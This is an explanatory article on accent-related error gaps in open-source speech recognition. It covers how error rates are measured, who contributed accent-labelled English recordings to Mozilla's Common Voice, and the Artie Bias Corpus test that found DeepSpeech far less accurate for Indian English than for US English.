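# Accent Error Gaps in Open-Source Speech Recognition and Crowdsourced English Training Data

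## What an accent gap is and how it is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is software that turns recorded speech into text. It is used for video captions, dictation and voice assistants. The same recogniser can make far more errors for speakers with one accent than for speakers with another, and this difference is called the accent gap. The best-known figures come from a test of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser built by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. DeepSpeech got 40.5% of characters wrong for Indian English and 21.5% for US English. Most other studies count wrong words instead of characters, which gives different numbers for the same transcript.

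### Accent, dialect and second-language speech

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, including its stress and intonation as well as its vowels and consonants. The Conversation's *Do accents disappear*, by linguists at Kennesaw State University, describes accent as the sound component of a dialect, which also covers how a community forms words and puts them in order. A Bostonian who pronounces "far apart" as "fah apaht" has a Boston accent, while the habitual "be" of African American English, as in "she be working", belongs to the dialect's grammar. Recognisers make errors on both, but in many tests the speakers read set sentences aloud, so the recordings differ in pronunciation, microphones and background noise but not in grammar.

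*Things linguists know about language*, a chapter from a linguistics textbook, explains that everyone has an accent, because accents are differences between sound systems and nobody can speak without a sound system. The chapter treats "standard English" as an idealisation that no actual speaker matches. Studies of speech recognisers still need a comparison group, and they usually choose speakers of Mainstream US English, the variety Americans tend to think of as neutral, although these speakers have accents too.

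People who grew up speaking English have accents that vary with region and social group. People who learned it after another language usually carry over part of the first language's sound system. For instance, Spanish does not distinguish the opening sounds of "sheep" and "cheap", so a Spanish speaker may pronounce "chair" as "share". Such an accent has little to do with how well the person knows English. Some speakers of Indian English grew up with the language and others learned it later, so a test group labeled "Indian" can contain both, and the label does not indicate how many of each.

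### How a recogniser learns

Developers train a recogniser on recordings paired with transcripts. The software cuts the audio into short overlapping slices, commonly one every hundredth of a second, and turns each slice into numbers describing how much energy the sound has at different frequencies. From those numbers, a neural network outputs a probability for every letter of the alphabet at each moment. Training compares these probabilities with the correct transcript and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that transcript more probable. Repeating this over thousands of hours of speech produces a working recogniser. The transcripts don't have to mark where in the recording each letter falls, because the training method in DeepSpeech, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), considers every possible alignment of letters to audio.

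The acoustic model connects sounds with letters, but it can't distinguish words that sound identical. Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate*, the announcement of the first DeepSpeech release in November 2017, gives the example of "pause" and "paws". After the words "the cat has tiny", only "paws" is likely. A language model, which is trained on text, helps choose between such words by assigning a probability to each sequence of words. Adding one to DeepSpeech cut its word error rate from 16% to 6.5% on the easier portion of LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of English audiobook recordings. The accents in that portion are closer to US English than those in the rest, so the 6.5% is a poor guide to how well the system recognized speakers with other accents.

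Aalto University's *Speech Recognition*, a chapter of an online textbook, writes the combination as a formula. Given the observed audio O, the recogniser outputs the word sequence H that maximises

P(O | H) × P(H)

The acoustic model gives P(O | H), the probability of that audio if someone had spoken those words. The language model gives P(H), the probability of anyone saying those words at all. Older recognisers kept these parts separate and, as *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes, put a hand-curated pronunciation model between them. Many newer ones, such as OpenAI's Whisper, combine everything in one network, which still uses both kinds of information and learns its language model from its training transcripts.

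The formula helps to explain why a recogniser gets unfamiliar pronunciations wrong. Suppose nearly all the training speakers pronounced "chair" with a "ch", and a Spanish speaker says it with a "sh". The acoustic model rates the audio as nine times as probable under "share" as under "chair". The recogniser will still output "chair" if the language model rates it more than nine times as probable as "share" in that context, as it might after "she sat down on the". After "he asked for a", it probably won't, and the recogniser will output "share". With more Spanish-accented recordings in the training data, the acoustic model's ratio would have been smaller.

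*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), states that speech is generally easier to recognise in the variety that the system was trained on. The language model can add further errors. Aalto University's chapter describes recognisers that give the language model too much weight and so replace what the speaker said with something more usual. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, describes a related fault, in which the language model treats valid dialect grammar as a mistake because its training text contained so little of it. These explanations do not establish how large the effect is in any particular test, where one group's recordings may also be noisier than another's, or its sentences harder.

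### What "open-source" covers

Researchers can test whether training data causes an accent gap only if they know what the data was. Open-source recognisers are useful for this, although the term covers different degrees of openness. Developers often publish only some of the code, trained weights and training recordings.

Whisper is a common example of a partly open model. OpenAI released the weights and the code for running the model, but withheld the training code and the 680,000 hours of training audio. People outside the company can therefore measure Whisper's errors on Indian or Scottish speech, but cannot count how much of that speech it was trained on. Carnegie Mellon University's Open Whisper-style Speech Model (OWSM) follows the same design, but uses a fully open toolkit and about 180,000 hours of publicly available data. Its sources include LibriSpeech and Common Voice, Mozilla's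 public collection of sentences that volunteers read aloud and check.

DeepSpeech falls between the two. Mozilla published the code and a trained model, and named several of the collections used to train the 2017 release. Reuben Morais, an engineer on the project, put the total at about 3,000 hours. Some of the named collections, such as LibriSpeech, were free. Mozilla had to buy others, such as the telephone conversations in Fisher and Switchboard, and it got more recordings by asking broadcasters and university language departments. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about the kind of speech the model was trained on, but cannot assemble the same data and repeat the training.

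If training recordings have accent labels, researchers can count the hours for each accent, or retrain a model on a different mix of accents and see whether its errors change. Without those labels, even full access to the recordings is of limited use. With a closed commercial service, researchers can do little more than submit audio and score the transcripts.

### Word error rate and character error rate

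Scoring starts from a reference transcript, the words that the speaker actually said. The word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the recogniser substituted, D the number it left out, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. The character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to characters. *Stringalign* (2026), which presents a software tool for evaluating transcripts, defines both on the optimal alignment of the two texts, meaning the one that needs the fewest edits to turn one text into the other.

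A recogniser might transcribe the spoken sentence "the river runs past the old stone mill at night" as "the river run past old stone meal at night".

| Spoken | the | river | runs | past | the | old | stone | mill | at | night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | the | river | run | past | – | old | stone | meal | at | night |
| Word errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
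| Character edits | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two substitutions and one deletion in ten words give a WER of 30%. At the character level, "runs" loses one letter, the missing "the" accounts for three letters and a space, and changing "mill" to "meal" takes two substitutions. These 7 edits in 47 characters, including spaces, give a CER of about 15%.

CER is usually lower than WER, because one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error in WER, while CER still counts the word's other letters as correct. No formula converts one figure into the other. If the recogniser had output "the rivers run past the old stone mills at night", three of the ten words would have been wrong, so the WER would again have been 30%. But only three characters would have needed changing, so the CER would have been about 6%. If those two transcripts came from speakers with different accents, the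 gap between them would be zero in WER but more than eight percentage points in CER.

Insertions can push either rate above 100%. In one recording used in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (2026), a recogniser transcribed "summer's" as "some of us". Standard scoring counts one substitution and two insertions, so the WER would be 300% if "summer's" were the whole recording. The study counts one error, on the grounds that the recogniser misinterpreted a single stretch of sound. Studies also differ in how they standardise the texts before counting errors. Most remove punctuation and capital letters, and many treat "I'm" and "I am", or US and British spellings, as equal. Without the spelling rule, writing "color" for a British speaker's "colour" counts as an error even though the recogniser identified the word correctly.

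### The gap in points and as a ratio

The simplest measure of an accent gap is the difference between two groups' error rates, in percentage points. Another is the gap ratio, which is the higher rate divided by the lower. Two recognisers can have the same difference but very different ratios. If one has a WER of 10% for one accent and 5% for another, and a second has 40% and 35%, both have a gap of 5 points. But the worse-served speakers get twice as many errors as the other group with the first recogniser (a ratio of 2.0), and only about a seventh more with the second (1.14).

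The point gap and the ratio can move in opposite directions. If a new release lowers the error rate for one accent from 20% to 8% and for another from 10% to 2%, the point gap narrows from 10 to 6 while the ratio doubles from 2 to 4. Someone could accurately cite the first change as progress or the second as neglect. Reporting both error rates avoids this problem because readers can calculate either measure from them. Some studies divide the point gap by the comparison group's error rate and call the result a relative gap, which equals the ratio minus one.

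With more than two accents, researchers also have to decide which pair to compare. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the WER for a standard accent, either Mainstream US or Standard Southern British English, from the WER for the accent with the worst average. *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of voice assistants for banking and finance, uses the difference between the highest and lowest WERs among accent groups, with no accent fixed as the standard. The gap between two accents also depends on the recogniser. In the banking and finance study, one version of Qwen3-ASR had a spread of 9.4 points across all accents, mostly because its WER for Scottish speakers reached 22.2%, while a version of Nemotron had a spread of 2.3 points and the same WER for Scottish and southern English speakers.

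A small gap also doesn't prove that a recogniser works well. Lin and colleagues caution that a recogniser can perform equally badly for every group. *Semantic Communications for Speech Recognition* (2021) reports that a sentence is generally accepted to be readable when its CER is below about 15%. This threshold is rough, but both DeepSpeech figures are above it, including the one for US English.

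Error rates weigh all words equally, though some errors matter more to users than others. In the river sentence, losing "the" does no harm, while "meal" for "mill" changes the meaning, but each adds the same amount to the WER. In medical dictation, the wrong word may be a drug name or a dose, and Lin and colleagues cite studies that found higher error rates there for accented speech. They also cite evidence that commercial recognisers in automatically scored job interviews transcribe second-language speakers less accurately than first-language speakers. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that caption errors lower people's evaluations of both the speaker and the content.

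*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson. Participants said they repeated themselves, over-pronounced words and switched to another way of speaking to get the software to work. Many blamed themselves for the failures, even though they recognised that the systems weren't designed with them in mind. The survey covered only regular users of voice technology, so it leaves out people who had already given up on it.

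## Common Voice: who recorded the crowdsourced English data

Mozilla started Common Voice in July 2017, partly so that recognisers could be trained on a wider range of speakers, which is one way to reduce an accent gap. When it released the first English recordings that November, Mozilla wrote that existing services often couldn't understand people with different accents, and blamed the data used to train them. It hoped that volunteers would create a "globally representative dataset". The first release contained nearly 400,000 recordings from about 20,000 people, totalling about 500 hours. By March 2026 the English collection had grown to 3,766 hours. Most contributors had given no accent, and more than half of the clips with an accent label came from speakers who chose United States or England English.

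### How a recording enters the collection

A volunteer reads a sentence aloud from a screen and submits the recording. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether it matches the sentence. Two votes in favour make the clip valid and two against make it invalid, so no clip needs more than three listeners. Only valid clips go into the official training and test sets (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, *Common Voice*, 2019). In version 25.0 of the English collection, 73% of clips were valid, 12% were invalid and 15% were still waiting for enough votes.

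The vote is a loose check on whether the speaker read the words correctly. *Can we use Common Voice to train a Multi-Speaker TTS system?* (2022) reports mispronounced unfamiliar words in the collection and some German recordings in the English set. Listeners may also reject a correct reading because they don't know the accent. Markl (2022), in *Mind the data gap(s)*, notes that Mozilla asks listeners to allow for differences in accent but doesn't take the listeners' own backgrounds into account. If listeners rejected unfamiliar accents more often, the valid clips would over-represent speakers who are easy to understand, and tests on those clips would understate the accent gap. The published summary doesn't give rejection rates by accent, but researchers could calculate them from the entry for each clip, which includes its votes and any accent the speaker gave.

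Contributors can also state their age, gender and accent, but they don't have to. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *why metadata matters*, Common Voice asks for these details so that people can identify bias in the data. Many other collections, including the audiobook collection LibriSpeech, have no accent labels, which makes them less useful for studying accents.

### What the English set contains

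The Common Voice (2026) datasheet for version 25.0 lists 2,574,404 English clips from 99,724 speakers. The table below adds the average clips per speaker and a row for speakers who did not specify an accent, both calculated from the datasheet's figures.

| Accent label | Clips | Share of clips | Speakers | Clips per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 572,552 | 22.2% | 10,918 | 52 |
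| England | 203,338 | 7.9% | 3,419 | 59 |
| India and South Asia | 152,535 | 5.9% | 3,011 | 51 |
| Canada | 98,459 | 3.8% | 1,214 | 81 |
| Australia | 69,328 | 2.7% | 941 | 74 |
| Scotland | 68,091 | 2.6% | 267 | 255 |
| Southern Africa | 60,057 | 2.3% | 429 | 140 |
| New Zealand | 20,763 | 0.8% | 229 | 91 |
| Eight smaller labels | 39,172 | 1.5% | 1,129 | 35 |
| Other | 199,478 | 7.7% | 1,651 | 121 |
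| No label | 1,090,631 | 42.4% | 76,516 | 14 |

Accent labels cover about 58% of the clips but only 23% of the speakers, assuming that nobody appears under two labels. The shares differ because people who gave an accent recorded 64 clips on average, compared with 14 for people who didn't. The typical contributor therefore read a few sentences and left without filling in a profile.

The number of clips also doesn't reliably indicate the number of speakers. There were eleven times as many South Asian speakers as Scottish speakers, but they recorded only a little over twice as many clips. The 267 Scottish speakers averaged 255 clips each, but the datasheet doesn't show whether most of them contributed steadily or a handful recorded thousands each. A recogniser that uses these clips is trained on about 100 hours of Scottish English, much of which may come from a few people with their own microphones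 and habits of speech. The researchers Maison and Estève ran training experiments to test how much the variety of speakers matters.

Some labels combine accents that listeners would easily tell apart. "India and South Asia" covers India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, so a result for this group isn't strictly a result for Indian English. The label also mixes first-language and second-language speakers. All US speakers share one label, whether they come from Boston or Texas, and there is no separate label for African American English. The only African label on the list covers South Africa, Zimbabwe and Namibia, so there is no label for Nigerians or Kenyans.

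Men recorded 43% of all clips and women 18%. Nearly all the rest came from speakers who gave no gender. About half of the people who gave an age were in their twenties. If one accent group has more women or older speakers than another, a difference in error rates between the groups can reflect gender or age as well as accent.

The English set now grows slowly. It had 1,087 hours in the June 2019 release that Ardila and colleagues describe. Version 23.0, from September 2025, had 3,746 hours according to its Common Voice datasheet, and version 25.0 had only 20 more six months later. Common Voice's *Release live*, which announced version 26.0 in June 2026, reports 598 additional hours across all languages. It gives no accent figures for English and doesn't name English among the fastest-growing languages. The proportions in the table are unlikely to have changed much.

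### From a fixed list to contributors' own words

At first, contributors chose their accent from a fixed list, mostly of countries, and had to suggest new entries through GitHub, a site for sharing code. Mozilla knew countries were a crude measure. Common Voice's *Feedback needed*, a draft strategy from 2019, ranked a speaker's city as the most useful information, followed by region and then country. It proposed letting people say for themselves where their accents came from.

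After consulting linguists, the Common Voice team decided that people are not good at judging how they sound. It planned to stop asking about accent and instead ask contributors where they grew up and where else they had lived for more than five years. Common Voice would publish approximate coordinates, and only for regions with at least 100 speakers. Linguists could use the coordinates to group speakers by likely pronunciation.

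The released data doesn't reflect that plan. Version 25.0 has a field for accents but none for places lived. The Mozilla Foundation announced in *Languages and Common Voice* that from December 2021 people could describe their accents freely and add as many as they liked. It said some contributors felt marginalised by the existing tags and wanted to identify their speech in ways that represented them. Contributors could still choose from the old list. The change gave people more control over how they described their accents, but didn't address the linguists' objection that such descriptions are unreliable.

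Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, examined the accent entries of 14,822 contributors to version 11. They merged different wordings of the same accent ("Midwestern United States" had about ten) and split entries that listed several accents. This produced 164 distinct accents, 16 from the preset list and 148 from contributors' own descriptions.

About two-thirds of the 164 descriptions were geographical. Many were narrower than a country, such as Midwestern United States (17 speakers) or London (two). Others were broader, such as "European" and "Slavic" (six each). Some people said they were non-native speakers or spoke English as a second language, which the preset list gave them no way to record. Others described the strength of their accent, or called their speech "educated", "sultry" or "sassy". One contributor wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent", referring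 to Received Pronunciation, the traditional prestige accent of England. Reid and Williams divided this entry into an Indian accent, an RP accent and a marker of strength.

These descriptions show how much the country labels leave out, but there are too few to estimate error rates for most of the accents. Even the common descriptions came from fewer than twenty people, out of the nearly 15,000 who gave an accent. Reid and Williams also point out that the preset list probably influenced what people wrote, and that nobody checks the accents. Volunteers vote on a clip's words but not on its accent label.

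### Markl's audit of version 7.0

Markl examined an earlier release, version 7.0 from 2021, to find out whose speech was missing. It had 2,015 hours of valid English speech and over 75,000 speakers, but 51% of the recordings had no accent label. Most of the labelled ones were US English or the English of England, and few speakers came from the Global South. Markl concluded that the collection did not quite meet its goal of diversity for English, and that the missing labels made its diversity hard to assess. The unlabelled share has since fallen to 42% of clips.

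Markl also reports that 15% of speakers identified as female and 45% as male. These are probably percentages of clips rather than speakers, since Common Voice's summaries usually count clips. In version 25.0, women recorded 18% of the clips but made up less than 6% of the speakers, because so many speakers gave no gender.

Mozilla invited everyone to contribute, including second-language speakers, so Markl considered why some groups did not. Recording requires a suitable device, free time and some technical confidence, which favours younger and wealthier people. Ideas about what counts as "good" English may discourage people with less prestigious accents. Others may not want their voices used in commercial technology. The website did not require personal details or strongly encourage people to give them, which helps explain the missing labels.

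Requiring an accent label would fill that gap, but Markl expects that some people would stop contributing and others would enter false information. She suggests explaining more clearly how Common Voice uses the details, and running local campaigns with the communities concerned. For comparison, she describes Switchboard-2, a collection of US telephone conversations from the late 1990s. Its research team paid the speakers and recorded where each had grown up, so its documentation was much fuller than Common Voice's. But its speakers were a much narrower group, mostly students at US universities, and almost all appeared to be native speakers of US English.

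### One ID, several people

The speaker counts depend on the client ID, an anonymous code that Common Voice attaches to each contributor's clips. In *Quantifying and Reducing Speaker Heterogeneity within the Common Voice Corpus*, Zhang, Farhadipour and colleagues (2025) point out that several people can record under the same ID. This might happen when a family or a class shares an account. Everyone on the account gets the same accent label, whether or not it fits.

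Researchers can look for such cases with a speaker verification model, which turns each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice. Recordings of the same person should produce similar lists. The method compares one clip from each ID with all its other clips and scores their similarity, up to a maximum of 1. Researchers exclude clips that score below 0.4 because they probably come from someone else. *TidyVoice* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to 81 languages and also checked 4,907 IDs that had clips in more than one language. In 433 of them, about 9%, different people had probably recorded the different languages. That rate doesn't apply to English contributors in general, because most of them may have recorded in only one language. The model can also mistake one person for two if the microphone or the language changes.

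One person can also have several IDs. Common Voice puts each speaker's clips in only one of the training, development and test sets, so that recognisers aren't tested on voices they were trained on. But it can only separate speakers by ID, so someone with two IDs could end up in both the training and test data. The recogniser would then look better on that person's accent than it would be for a new speaker with the same accent. In *Identity Disambiguation in Common Voice*, Lin, Šterns and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work often overlooked this problem. They propose an automated way to find both shared and duplicate IDs, and an AI system that sorts the free-text accents into standard categories for a person to check. They described the plan in June 2026 without results.

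### What this means for accent comparisons

Because many clips have no accent label, it is impossible to say how much speech from each accent a recogniser has trained on. If the labels are correct, at least 5.9% of the clips come from speakers with Indian or South Asian accents. The share would be 48% if all the unlabelled clips did too, and about 10%, or some 265,000 clips, if the unlabelled clips had the same mix of accents as the labelled ones. The 10% estimate is more reasonable than either extreme, but contributors who gave no accent recorded far fewer clips each and may also differ in accent. A study that attributes a large error gap to "only 5.9%" Indian English in training would be assuming that none of the unlabelled speech is Indian English.

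Researchers normally leave unlabelled clips out of tests, so they measure errors only for people who chose to give an accent. These people recorded more, and may have had more practice or better equipment. If so, the measured error rates will be too low. The gap between accent groups, in percentage points, may still be roughly right if the effect is the same in every group, but it will be wrong if the effect is larger in one of them.

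Researchers also group the labels in different ways. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) merges 14 accents into 8 because some had only a few hours of training data. *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) sorts clips by matching words in the label. Any label containing "india" counts as Indian unless it also mentions US English or the English of England. Since the preset label reads "India and South Asia", this can include Pakistani and Sri Lankan speakers. Labels containing "england english" count as UK speech, which leaves out anyone who chose only Scottish or Welsh English. The study then keeps the 50 clips per accent that volunteer listeners rated highest, which removes bad recordings but may also favour speakers the volunteers found easy to follow. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025), which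 used the first version of Common Voice, treats "African" as one of six second-language accents. In the current list, the code "african" stands for Southern Africa, where many people grow up speaking English.

Test sets are small once researchers divide them by accent. Common Voice sets the size of its official test set from the total number of clips, regardless of accent, aiming for a margin of error of 1% at 99% confidence. In version 25.0, this gave 16,403 test clips for all English speakers together. *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* used test data with 1,590 US clips, 708 Indian and 401 from England. An error rate for one accent is therefore much less certain than one for the whole set. The clips in that paper's test data came from many people, though, with about two per speaker, compared with more than 50 per speaker in the training data.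 If a researcher instead drew test clips at random from the whole collection, a few prolific Scottish contributors could determine the result for Scotland. Faulty transcripts also distort the results of a small test more. For the Artie Bias Corpus, researchers rechecked 1,712 Common Voice test clips before using them to compare groups.

Wikipedia supplied 93% of the sentences that speakers read aloud in version 25.0, and one sample on the datasheet is "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney." Prepared text leaves out most dialect grammar and vocabulary, so a recogniser that handles Scottish or Indian speakers well on these sentences may still fail when they use their own words. A reader who stumbles over "renal" also adds errors that come more from the text than from the accent, and second-language readers may stumble more often.

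Common Voice's official sets exclude repeated sentences, so two accent groups in the test set never read the same text. Differences in sentence difficulty should roughly cancel out over thousands of clips, but they may not over a few hundred. The Speech Accent Archive, another public collection, avoids this problem by having every speaker read the same passage, though the passage covers very few words.

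Common Voice has begun to collect unscripted answers to questions, but it has little English so far. The March 2026 release had 18 hours of English from 596 people, of which 7 hours were valid, according to its datasheet (Common Voice, 2026). The fields listed for this collection's first English release include age and gender but not accent (Common Voice, 2025).

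## DeepSpeech and the Artie Bias Corpus: Indian and US English

In *Artie Bias Corpus*, Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues (2020) tested DeepSpeech on 1,712 Common Voice clips and found error rates of 40.5% for Indian English and 21.5% for US English. Josh Meyer was lead scientist at Artie, a mobile game company, and a research fellow at Mozilla, according to Biometric Update's *Mobile game company Artie releases demographic bias detection for voice technologies*.

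Meyer and colleagues mainly wanted to publish recordings that anyone could use to check a recogniser for error gaps between groups. They knew of no free and open collection for this purpose. An earlier test of YouTube's captions had used 62 isolated words read by 80 people, but its recordings had no open licence. Meyer and colleagues demonstrated their collection on DeepSpeech. They preferred an open recogniser because companies update closed ones on an unknown schedule, which makes a test hard to repeat.

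### Choosing the clips

The corpus starts from the official English test set in Common Voice's June 2019 release. Meyer and colleagues took the 1,903 clips whose speakers had given an age, a gender or an accent. Volunteers had already approved all of them, but many didn't match their transcripts, so the researchers listened again and kept only clips that received two out of three votes. This removed 167 clips. They also dropped 22 recordings of children, one sung clip and one with problematic text. The remaining 1,712 clips last about 2.4 hours, an average of five seconds each.

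All the checkers were native speakers of American English, so they could have unfairly rejected unfamiliar accents, as Common Voice's volunteers could. The rejection rates show no sign of this.

| Accent label | Clips before checking | Clips kept | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 616 | 558 | 9.4% |
| India | 281 | 264 | 6.0% |
| England | 151 | 131 | 13.2% |
| Canada | 55 | 42 | 23.6% |
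| Twelve smaller labels | 141 | 131 | 7.1% |
| Other | 33 | 24 | 27.3% |
| No label | 626 | 562 | 10.2% |

The checkers removed a smaller share of Indian clips than of US clips. Canada had the highest removal rate of any sizeable country, although Americans know Canadian accents well. The checkers may instead have been too lenient with Indian speakers because they couldn't tell a misreading from an accent. At the US removal rate, they would have removed about ten more Indian clips. If those ten clips were faulty and had error rates 40 points above the Indian average, they would have raised that average by only about 1.5 points.

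The checkers often disagreed about which clips were bad. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.51 for one pair, and 0.28 and 0.29 for the other two. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It tends to be low when almost everything belongs in one category, as it did here. If two checkers each rejected a tenth of the clips, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they gave the same verdict on 87% of them, but that when one rejected a clip, the other also rejected it only about a third of the time. Some faulty transcripts probably remain in the corpus, and they raise the measured error rates for every group.

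Nobody could check the accent labels, and the largest group in the finished corpus, with 562 clips, has no label. Meyer and colleagues had the impression that a large percentage of the speakers had non-native accents, and suspected that these people had chosen "other" or left the field blank. Only the US, Indian and England groups had enough clips to compare. Men recorded 1,431 of the clips and women 257, and nearly half the clips came from people in their twenties.

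### DeepSpeech 0.5.1 and its training data

The acoustic model in DeepSpeech 0.5.1, the version tested, is a six-layer neural network. One layer is recurrent, meaning it carries information from one slice of audio to the next. In the 2017 release that Mozilla described, this layer read the audio both forwards and backwards, so it needed the whole recording. In 0.5.1 it only reads forwards, so the model can transcribe people while they are still talking.

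A second component, the decoder, brings in the language model. It keeps a set of candidate transcripts, extends them as the audio goes on and ranks them by a score:

score = log P(text | audio) + 0.75 × log P(text) + 1.85 × number of words

The first two terms come from the acoustic model and the language model. The third is a bonus for each word, to offset the language model's tendency to favour short transcripts. The weights are those Mozilla listed for this release.

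Mozilla changed the training data several times. In the table, WER refers to the clean test portion of LibriSpeech.

| Release | Training data | Common Voice included? | WER on LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4.0 | Fisher, Switchboard, LibriSpeech, early copy of Common Voice | Yes | 8.26% |
| 0.5.1 | Fisher, Switchboard, LibriSpeech | No | 8.22% |
| 0.6.0 | Fisher, Switchboard, LibriSpeech, Common Voice, about 1,700 hours of radio | Yes | 7.5% |
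| 0.7.0 | Same collections as 0.6.0 | Yes | 5.97% |
| 0.9.0 to 0.9.3 | Same collections, with artificial noise | Yes | 7.06% |

For version 0.4, Mozilla used a copy of Common Voice taken before its public release. A reply in *Questions about speech corpora for pre-trained model*, a thread on Mozilla's forum, lists 3,860 hours of data for 0.4.1: 2,000 from Fisher, 260 from Switchboard, 1,000 from LibriSpeech and about 600 from Common Voice. According to the thread, Mozilla called the model American, even though Common Voice has speakers with all kinds of accents, because Fisher, which is mostly American, dominated the data.

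Version 0.5.1 was trained without Common Voice data. If the other collections stayed the same size, its training data totalled about 3,260 hours, more than two-thirds of which were telephone conversations. Meyer and colleagues describe Switchboard as entirely US English and Fisher as heavily skewed towards North American English. LibriSpeech has no accent statistics, but its makers designed it to favour US English. Mozilla also chose which weights to release by their performance on clean LibriSpeech recordings, so other accents had little influence on that choice.

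The 40.5% is therefore the error rate of a recogniser that had probably been trained on very little Indian English. It is not evidence about the effects of training on crowdsourced speech, although people often cite it that way. The confusion is understandable because the test clips come from Common Voice, and the releases just before and after 0.5.1 were trained on it. Using 0.5.1 did make the test cleaner, because 0.4 was trained on an early copy of Common Voice, which might have included some of the speakers in the test set.

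Mozilla put Common Voice back into the training data in version 0.6, released in December 2019. Mozilla's *DeepSpeech 0.6* (2019) reports that Common Voice and the three older collections came to 3,816 hours, and that radio programmes from the Washington public station WAMU brought the total to roughly 5,500. Common Voice's share would then have been about a tenth. The announcement acknowledged that most of the data was still American and that the model didn't perform as well as it could on other accents. The release notes, *DeepSpeech 0.6.0*, still described the model as "trained on American English".

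The notes for Mozilla's *DeepSpeech 0.7.0* contain no warning about accents. In the notes for *DeepSpeech 0.9.3*, Mozilla said that the model works best on clear recordings with little noise and "has a bias towards US male accents". This warning shows that the developers still saw a problem after they had added Common Voice, but Mozilla gave no error rates by accent, so we can't tell from it whether the gap had narrowed since 0.5.1.

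### A gap of 19 points

Meyer and colleagues ran the whole corpus through DeepSpeech 0.5.1 with its standard language model. They reported character error rates so that other researchers could use the same method for the many languages that don't put spaces between words.

| Group | Clips | CER | Difference from US English | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 558 | 21.50% | – | – |
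| England | 131 | 25.06% | 3.56 points | 0.080 |
| India | 264 | 40.50% | 19.00 points | 8.54 × 10⁻³² |

The gap ratio for Indian English was 1.88, meaning DeepSpeech got nearly twice as many characters wrong for Indian speakers as for US speakers. The p-values come from a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the difference between group averages with the variation among clips within each group. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the groups really had the same average. It is practically zero for India but above the usual cut-off of 0.05 for England, so the researchers didn't count the England difference as significant.

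DeepSpeech may still have recognised speakers from England less accurately than Americans. The published averages and p-values imply that error rates for single clips had a standard deviation of about 21 points. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 16 to 22 points for the Indian gap, and slightly below zero to 7.5 points for the England gap. With only 131 clips, the test could easily have missed a real gap of four or five points. Meyer and colleagues also warn that the corpus may be too small to detect some biases.

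DeepSpeech also did poorly on US speakers. It got 8.22% of words wrong on clean LibriSpeech recordings but 21.5% of characters wrong for Americans in the Artie clips, even though character error rates are usually lower than word error rates. Accent can't account for most of this gap. The Artie speakers recorded themselves on their own equipment, while the training data consisted of telephone calls and audiobooks. Another model trained on audiobooks had similar trouble. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, compared it with a LibriSpeech-trained version of wav2vec 2.0, an open model from Facebook. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on clean LibriSpeech, but on the Artie corpus, with all accents combined, wav2vec 2.0 got 24.5% wrong and Whisper 6.2%.

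### Other explanations for the gap

The ANOVA treats every clip as independent, but clips from the same person share a voice, a microphone and a room. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the p-value suggests, though Meyer and colleagues don't report how many speakers were in each group, so we can't tell how much larger. The gap would probably survive a correction. If the Indian clips came from only 50 people and the US clips from 100, and each person's clips counted as only one clip, the 95% interval would widen to about 12 to 26 points, still well above zero. It would be a more serious problem if a few people had recorded most of the Indian clips, and the published figures don't rule that out.

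Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues (2024), in *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset*, note that only a few studies use statistical models that account for differences between individual speakers. Their own tests of a voice assistant don't use such models, although they had 1,038 speakers. They also criticise the Artie corpus for its self-reported and missing labels, its small size and its many young, male and American speakers. This imbalance makes the averages for small groups less certain, but it wouldn't by itself produce a difference between Indian and US speakers.

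The ANOVA also rests on the doubtful assumption, stated by Meyer and colleagues, that the error rates of individual clips follow a normal distribution. The US clips have an average error rate of 21.5% and a standard deviation of about 21 points, so a normal distribution would put around one in seven of them below zero, which is impossible. The real distribution must be lopsided, with many good transcripts and some terrible ones. This matters little for the main result, because averages over hundreds of clips are much closer to normally distributed than the error rates of single clips.

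*AfriBED* (2026), which introduces a similar test for two Zambian languages, calls the Artie corpus the most popular of its kind but objects that its speaker groups read different sentences. But if Common Voice assigned sentences without regard to accent, the variation in error rates between clips already includes differences in sentence difficulty, and those differences seem unlikely to produce a 19-point gap over 264 clips.

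Recording quality is a more plausible explanation for the gap. Meyer and colleagues acknowledged that hardware and internet connections vary by region, so particular kinds of noise could correlate with particular accents. If Indian volunteers had worse microphones on average, that would account for part of the gap. The researchers said the effects of noise and accent were difficult to separate, and didn't try to. They could have measured background noise in each group, or added noise to the US clips to see how quickly the error rate rose. Later tests on newer Common Voice clips, including *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), have also found Indian speakers among the hardest to recognise, but those clips may have the same recording differences.

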